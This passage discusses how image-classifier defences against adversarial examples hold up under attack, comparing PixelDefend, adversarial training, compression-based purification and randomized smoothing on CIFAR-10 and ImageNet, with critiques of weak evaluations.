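A modest accuracy claim does not guarantee that a defence will hold up. PixelDefend and adversarial training both first reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at almost the same perturbation budget, but only adversarial training kept most of that accuracy under later attacks. The difference was already visible in the first tests, where attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded on more than half of the images and gave consistent results when restarted, while attacks on PixelDefend either ignored its cleaning step or failed completely.

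Adversarial training also adds no extra step when the network is in use. The finished model is an ordinary network, so standard attacks run on it as intended. Most of the broken defences added a random step, a cleaning step or a test for whether to refuse an input, each of which evaluators could mishandle.

A newer cleaning method may be a partial exception. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran ImageNet pictures through compressors that fill in realistic detail, then classified the rebuilt pictures. They attacked the whole system directly, and also trained a smooth stand-in for the compressor in case its gradients were misleading. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 39.00% with the best version, 26.68% with the same compressor at a less realistic setting, and 5.19% with ordinary JPEG compression. They conclude that misleading gradients do not explain the robustness. But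 most of their attacks took only ten steps, they tested the best version only against direct PGD, and 39.00% is below the average for adversarially trained ImageNet networks at that budget.

Räber and colleagues also criticize Lee and Kim, who broke DiffPure and then proposed an improved purifier. Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. Three years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had warned against reusing old attacks in this way.

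Adding a step at test time need not weaken a defence. Randomized smoothing adds noise and takes a vote, but its proof covers both. Adversarial training has no such proof, so its 44.04% accuracy under attack could still fall, though RobustBench lists the same figure in 2026 that AutoAttack gave in 2020.
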